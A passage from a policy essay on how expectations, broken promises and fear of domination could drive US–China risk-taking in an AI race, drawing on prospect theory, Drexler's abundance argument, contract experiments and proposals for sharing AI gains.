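But the result depends on racing alone being worth more than 60. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it risks war and loss of control. If those dangers cut the lone racer's payoff from 90 to 50, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. But neither state could be sure the other would, so how they value risky outcomes would matter again.

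Timing is another motive for taking risks. In *AI Race*, written when researchers were calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, Prasad and Welch argue that an AI race has no finish line, so a state can be vulnerable whenever it is behind. They worry that if China caught up with the United States but didn't expect to stay level, Xi might think his time to act on Taiwan was running out. They call this now-or-never feeling "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Nicholas Mulder, who finds it in some of China's Nationalist leaders in 1937 and Japan's leaders in 1941.

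Japanese planners had this preventive motive in 1941, and it resembles Beckley's view of China as a power near its peak. A disappointed state should be most dangerous just after it falls behind, whereas a state with a closing window should be most dangerous while it is doing well. Prasad and Welch conclude that the United States should widen its lead, so that China never sees a window. But if China's leaders had counted on catching up, a wider lead would disappoint them.

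Arbel and Tokson doubt that such windows would matter much, because AI knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. A state that expects to catch up within months has less reason to strike now and less time to feel a loss. This would not hold if AI improved itself so quickly that the follower never caught up.

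### Telling the explanations apart

Events so far don't distinguish between these explanations, because the United States is both ahead and worried, and China is behind but may not have expected to be in front. Some future events would. If American AI revenue collapsed for purely domestic reasons, fear of China should fall or stay the same, so any new willingness to confront China would point to disappointment or to politicians looking for someone to blame. Convincing proof that nuclear deterrents are safe from AI should calm frightened leaders but not disappointed ones. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the report forecasts what the country will gain, it could be a dated record of American expectations to compare with later behaviour.

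| What drives the risk-taking | Who gambles | When | What calms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortfall from expectations | The state furthest below what it had counted on, even if it is safe | Soon after a surprise, before its leaders adapt | Time, or a share close to the one they expected |
| Fear of a decisive strategic advantage | Any state that thinks its rival is about to dominate it, whatever it had expected | When the rival's AI starts improving itself quickly, or deterrents look vulnerable | Secure deterrents and evidence that the rival won't use its lead to attack |
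| A ruinous second place | Either state, including the leader | Throughout the race | Guarantees that make second place tolerable |
| A prisoner's dilemma | Both states | From the start, whoever is ahead | Monitoring and penalties that make racing alone a bad bet |
| A closing window | A state that is doing well now but expects to fall back | Before its decline | A slower shift in power, or a good chance of recovering later |
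| Companies selling a race | The state whose companies gain most from alarm | When contracts or regulations are at stake | Independent checks on claims about the rival |

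## Whether promises of shared abundance soften the loss or raise the expectation

A disappointed state should be calmer if it gets close to the share it had counted on, so a leading country might try promising its rivals a share before anyone has won. Eric Drexler has argued since 2018 that both sides would then have good reason to settle, because if AI makes the total to be shared far larger, each state gains more from securing a good share than from fighting for all of it.

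### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2018) suggested in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that fighting over resources might look silly if humanity had a thousand times as many of them. He returned to the idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Drexler (2024), an essay with the same title as the talk, sets out the reasoning step by step. "Paretotopian" is his word for a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off.

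He measures value on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of wealth is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose two actors each start with half of the world's resources. If the total is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but either would do much better by taking 90% of it. If it grows a thousandfold, half is so much that the rest adds little.

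The table quantifies this, measuring value in doublings of what an actor has today. The last column gives the chance of success an actor would need before trying to take 90%, if failure left it with only what it has now.

| Growth of the total | Settling for half | Taking 90% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 4.2 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.8 | 92% |

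Drexler adds that people can fully satisfy some wants, and that many people can use the same information without using it up. Those who care about being richer than others could stay richer while everyone lived well. He also expects opposition to an actor who grabs nearly everything, and support for one who aims for a reasonably fair outcome.

The last column of the table assumes that a failed attempt wipes out all the growth, as a nuclear war might, and its figures depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the two sides fight only over the division, and that the loser still gets 10% of the larger total. An actor would then need a 73% chance of success whether the total had grown 1.5 times or 1,000 times, because on a logarithmic scale the gaps between 10%, 50% and 90% are the same at every size. So abundance gives states a strong reason to avoid a war that would wreck it, but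 a much weaker reason to avoid a cyberattack that would only move some of it from one country to another.

In a footnote, Drexler admits that the logarithmic scale is also imperfect. On it, doubling a windfall of $100 million is worth as much as doubling an income of $100,000, yet he thinks most people would want the second far more. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which people view it, and that his argument works only if people in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion.

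The argument therefore depends on leaders' reference points. Leaders who measure from today see a choice between 1,000 times their present income and 1,800 times, and may not care much which they get. Leaders who already count on the 1,000 see a chance to nearly double it. Growth is also unlikely to come in one step. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen successive increases of 50%. If leaders got used to each one before bargaining over the next, they would always face the situation in the top row of the table, where Drexler himself sees strong incentives for greed.

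He also says that the prospect of abundance can change incentives only if people understand it in advance. But leaders who understand and believe in that prospect then expect abundance, and what they get can fall short.

### A promised 40 that delivers 30

Suppose the leaders of a trailing state fear it will get none of the gains from AI. The leading country promises the state 40 units, and the state's leaders believe the promise, but ten years later the state receives 30. In a second case, the leading country promises nothing and the state receives the same 30.

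Before the breakthrough, the promise discourages sabotage. Suppose sabotaging the leading country's programme would gain the trailing state 40 units if it worked and lose it 20 if it failed. Without a promise, its leaders expect nothing, and by Tversky and Kahneman's estimates (including probability weighting) they would try sabotage if they had about a 60% chance of success. With the promise, they expect the 40 anyway, so even certain success would gain them nothing more.

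After the 30 arrive, the promise does harm by making leaders more willing to gamble. Suppose sabotage would now raise the 30 to 40 if it worked and cut it to 20 if it failed. Leaders who had expected nothing see the 30 as a gain and would want about a 66% chance of success to risk it. Leaders who had counted on 40 see a loss of 10 and would accept a 36% chance.

The promise has therefore moved the danger from before the breakthrough to after it. That could suit the leading country, which may be much harder to attack by then. But the trailing state's leaders can work this out too, which gives them a reason to doubt the promise.

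Their doubts affect how much a broken promise hurts. The next table uses the earlier simple version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with η = 1 and λ = 2.

| What the leaders expected | Felt value of getting 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| An even chance of nothing or 40 | 35 |
| 25 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 10 |

Leaders who only half believed the promise of 40 are much less disappointed, but the promise also reassured them less when they were deciding whether to attack. A believable promise of 25 leaves them just as content with their 30 and reassures them from the start. Leaders who expect nothing are the most tempted to strike early, so the top row isn't a policy to copy.

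### Feeling entitled

A promise also differs from a forecast in whom a government can blame when it fails. A government that misses its own forecast may blame bad luck, but if a rival breaks a promise, it can blame the rival. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) bases a theory of contracts on this kind of grievance. It assumes that each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less is aggrieved and retaliates by "shading", which means keeping to the letter of the agreement while withholding goodwill. In the paper's example, a wedding caterer who feels underpaid may still deliver the cake but skimp on the ingredients and refuse last-minute requests.

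A party's shading does harm equal to θ times its grievance, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a buyer values a product at 100 and it costs the seller nothing to make. If they leave the price open until they depend on each other, the buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. At any price p, the buyer shades by θp and the seller by θ(100 − p), so together they destroy 100θ of value whatever the price. If they fix the price beforehand, neither has a grievance, so they destroy nothing.

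By this reasoning, a vague promise is worse than a modest one. If a leading country promises "between 20 and 40" and delivers 30, the receiving state feels it got 10 too little, and the leading country may feel it gave 10 too much. If it promises 30 and delivers 30, neither side has a grievance. "Shared abundance" is even vaguer because it specifies no share. A government can claim to have met its own vague target, but it has no such control over a rival's vague promise, which each side may interpret in its own favour.

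Hart and Moore think much of their analysis would also hold for agreements that aren't legally binding, which matters here because no court can make a great power keep a promise to share. The lack of a competitive market is a bigger obstacle. They expect people to accept fixed terms as fair because a competitive market set them, as sellers accept the going price when no other seller gets more. Two countries dividing the gains from AI have no such market to set a normal share.

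### What happened in the experiments

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested these predictions on 328 students in Zurich, in a paper that shares the theory's title, *Contracts as Reference Points*. Each buyer offered either a fixed price or a range from which the buyer would later pick the price, and sellers competed for the contract. The seller then delivered normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points and the buyer 40, so a seller who chose it was paying to hurt the buyer.

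When the seller's costs were low, sellers whose contracts fixed the price received about 41 points and delivered normal quality 94% of the time. Sellers whose contracts set a price range received about 51 points but delivered normal quality only 75% of the time. They retaliated more often despite receiving more, apparently because the contract had let them hope for a higher price.

Fehr and colleagues then lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, the lowest price a buyer could pay when costs were high. In high-cost cases, normal quality rose from 70% to 95%, even though sellers received slightly less. Only two sessions used the lower limit. In a third version, a random device, not an auction, set the terms. Prices were the same, but normal quality under fixed prices fell to 84%. A share that the leading country simply announced would probably seem no fairer to its rival than a random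 price did to these sellers.

The closest thing to a broken promise comes from *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2015), a larger follow-up with 692 participants. Buyers who chose a price range could announce what they planned to pay, without being bound by it. This helped on average. When costs were low, the rate of low quality under price ranges fell from 23% to 12%, compared with 4% under fixed prices. But buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one got low quality substantially more often. Buyers who announced nothing did about as well as those who announced low prices. Some buyers said afterwards that they had announced high prices to make their contracts more attractive, which was pointless because sellers were already competing for the contracts. A government that wants its rival's cooperation might make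 the same mistake and promise more than it will deliver.

In another part of the study, buyers could abandon the contract and set a new price. Buyers who cut the agreed price received low quality 52–55% of the time, compared with 6% for fixed-price contracts as a whole. Raising the price provoked no extra retaliation. The 52–55% figure is imprecise because buyers cut the price in only about one contract in twenty, but the gap is very wide.

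It is less clear whether talking helps. In *Let's Talk*, by Jordi Brandts, Gary Charness and Matthew Ellman, buyers and sellers who could communicate both earned more from flexible contracts than from rigid ones. In another paper, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that sellers mostly used communication to press for a larger share, and that those who didn't get it reacted even more harshly to low prices. *Let's Talk* had no competition between sellers before the contract, and in that respect its pairs were more like two governments negotiating over AI. Free conversation in that study made promises more credible and relations friendlier, but it may not do the same for rival great powers.

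The sellers in these studies paid a small, certain cost to do a known amount of harm, and never faced a gamble. The results therefore support a link between broken promises and low-cost retaliation, but not the claim that falling short of expected AI gains makes states more willing to take risks. Governments can also shade, by no longer policing chip smugglers, delaying inspections or interpreting a safety agreement as narrowly as its wording allows.

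### Which link each remedy would break

Modest official forecasts would act on the first link, how expectations form, because a government that never counts on 200 can't fall short of it. They cost nothing to publish, but ministers and companies use high forecasts to raise money, and a government can't control what its rival forecasts. Modest forecasts would also weaken Drexler's argument, because leaders who expect only moderate growth have more to gain by fighting over shares.

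Officials could also stop calling AI a race. The word makes the rival's position the reference point, so second place counts as a loss however rich the country in second place is. Dropping it would act on the second link, where an expectation becomes the standard for judging outcomes. Officials could instead describe their aims in terms of national income or better hospitals, as Chinese plans mostly do. März found that the way he presented a decision could shift people's reference points, which is some reason to think the wording matters. It won't matter much to leaders who fear domination, because they have reason to dread second place whatever it is called.

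A guaranteed minimum share would act on the third link by limiting how large the shortfall can be. In the second table above, leaders who had expected 25 were content with 30. But Hart and Moore's theory suggests that a minimum can still leave people resentful if they could have hoped for much more. The price-range contracts in the experiments guaranteed a minimum of about 40, and they were the ones that caused resentment, because the range went up to 140. A minimum would probably work better with a stated maximum close to it.

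A fixed percentage of the gains might be better still. If the gains were smaller than expected, the payment would shrink without anyone breaking a promise, although the receiving state could still be disappointed. The two countries would also have to agree on how to measure the gains, and the leading country would have a motive to understate them.

Early, visible payments would help the trailing state believe in the later ones. They would also set a firmer reference point, as the provisional bonuses seem to have done in Hossain and List's factory experiment. A leading country should therefore start with payments it can sustain. Suppose a state expects nothing at first, gets used to each year's payment by the next year, and receives 90 units over three years. With η = 1 and λ = 2, payments of 20, 30 and 40 have a felt value of 130, compared with 90 for the same payments in reverse order. The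 experiment on revised contracts is consistent with this, since sellers punished cuts and accepted increases. But the trailing state may take a small first payment as a sign that the leading country means to keep nearly everything.

### Proposals and adoption

Few proposals for sharing the gains have been put into practice. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they reached an extreme size relative to the world economy. This would fix the terms before anyone knew who had won, which is the right time under Hart and Moore's theory. No leading AI company appears to have signed one.

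In 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund to help countries that lack the means to develop and use AI. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither distributes income.

OpenAI once adopted a rule of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent, whose mission is to benefit humanity. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The shares may prove to be worth more or less than the old arrangement, but the terms changed within six years, before any windfall arrived.

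None of these schemes includes a specific offer to a great power that comes second in the race, the state best able to act on a grievance.

### Whether a rival would believe it

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Its analysis of why rivals might not believe that promise also applies to promises of income.

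The paper calls the first difficulty the power-shift problem. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Suppose the leading country deposits 50 units abroad and will forfeit them if it cuts its payments. The deposit is enough to deter a cut that would save 10. If the gains from AI then grow tenfold, the same proportional cut saves 100, which is more than the deposit, so the deposit would have to grow with the gains to remain a deterrent.

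The second problem, type shift, is that intentions change. A new government may not feel bound by the old one's promise, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive as domination becomes possible. Leaders normally have some reason to keep public commitments because breaking them is embarrassing. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so left them better off. Other countries could retaliate in future dealings only if the United States still needed something from them.

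*Demonstrating Restraint* nevertheless expresses cautious hope that reassurance can work, because it doesn't have to be complete. Rivals may already doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. The reassurance also needs to last only until they expect to catch up. The options include public pledges, rules in AI systems' specifications about respecting other countries' sovereignty, and "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to overrun its rivals. These measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and that it wanted to use it.

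Restraint would remove fear as a motive for preventive action, the last link in the chain. It would do nothing for a state that felt safe but had received 30 after counting on 40. Payments would be of little use to a state that fears domination, because the dominant country could stop them at any time. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. He also maintains that a poorer state can defend itself securely against a richer one, but he leaves the argument for that out of his essay.

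Payments could even add to the fear, because a state that came to rely on them would depend on something its rival could cut off, as Japan depended on American oil in 1941. On Copeland's theory, the state would become dangerous once it expected the payments to stop. If it owned data centres on its own soil, they would be harder to take away than a yearly payment. But they would also give the weaker state some of the computing power that the leading country's advantage depends on, which is what the American chip controls are meant to prevent.
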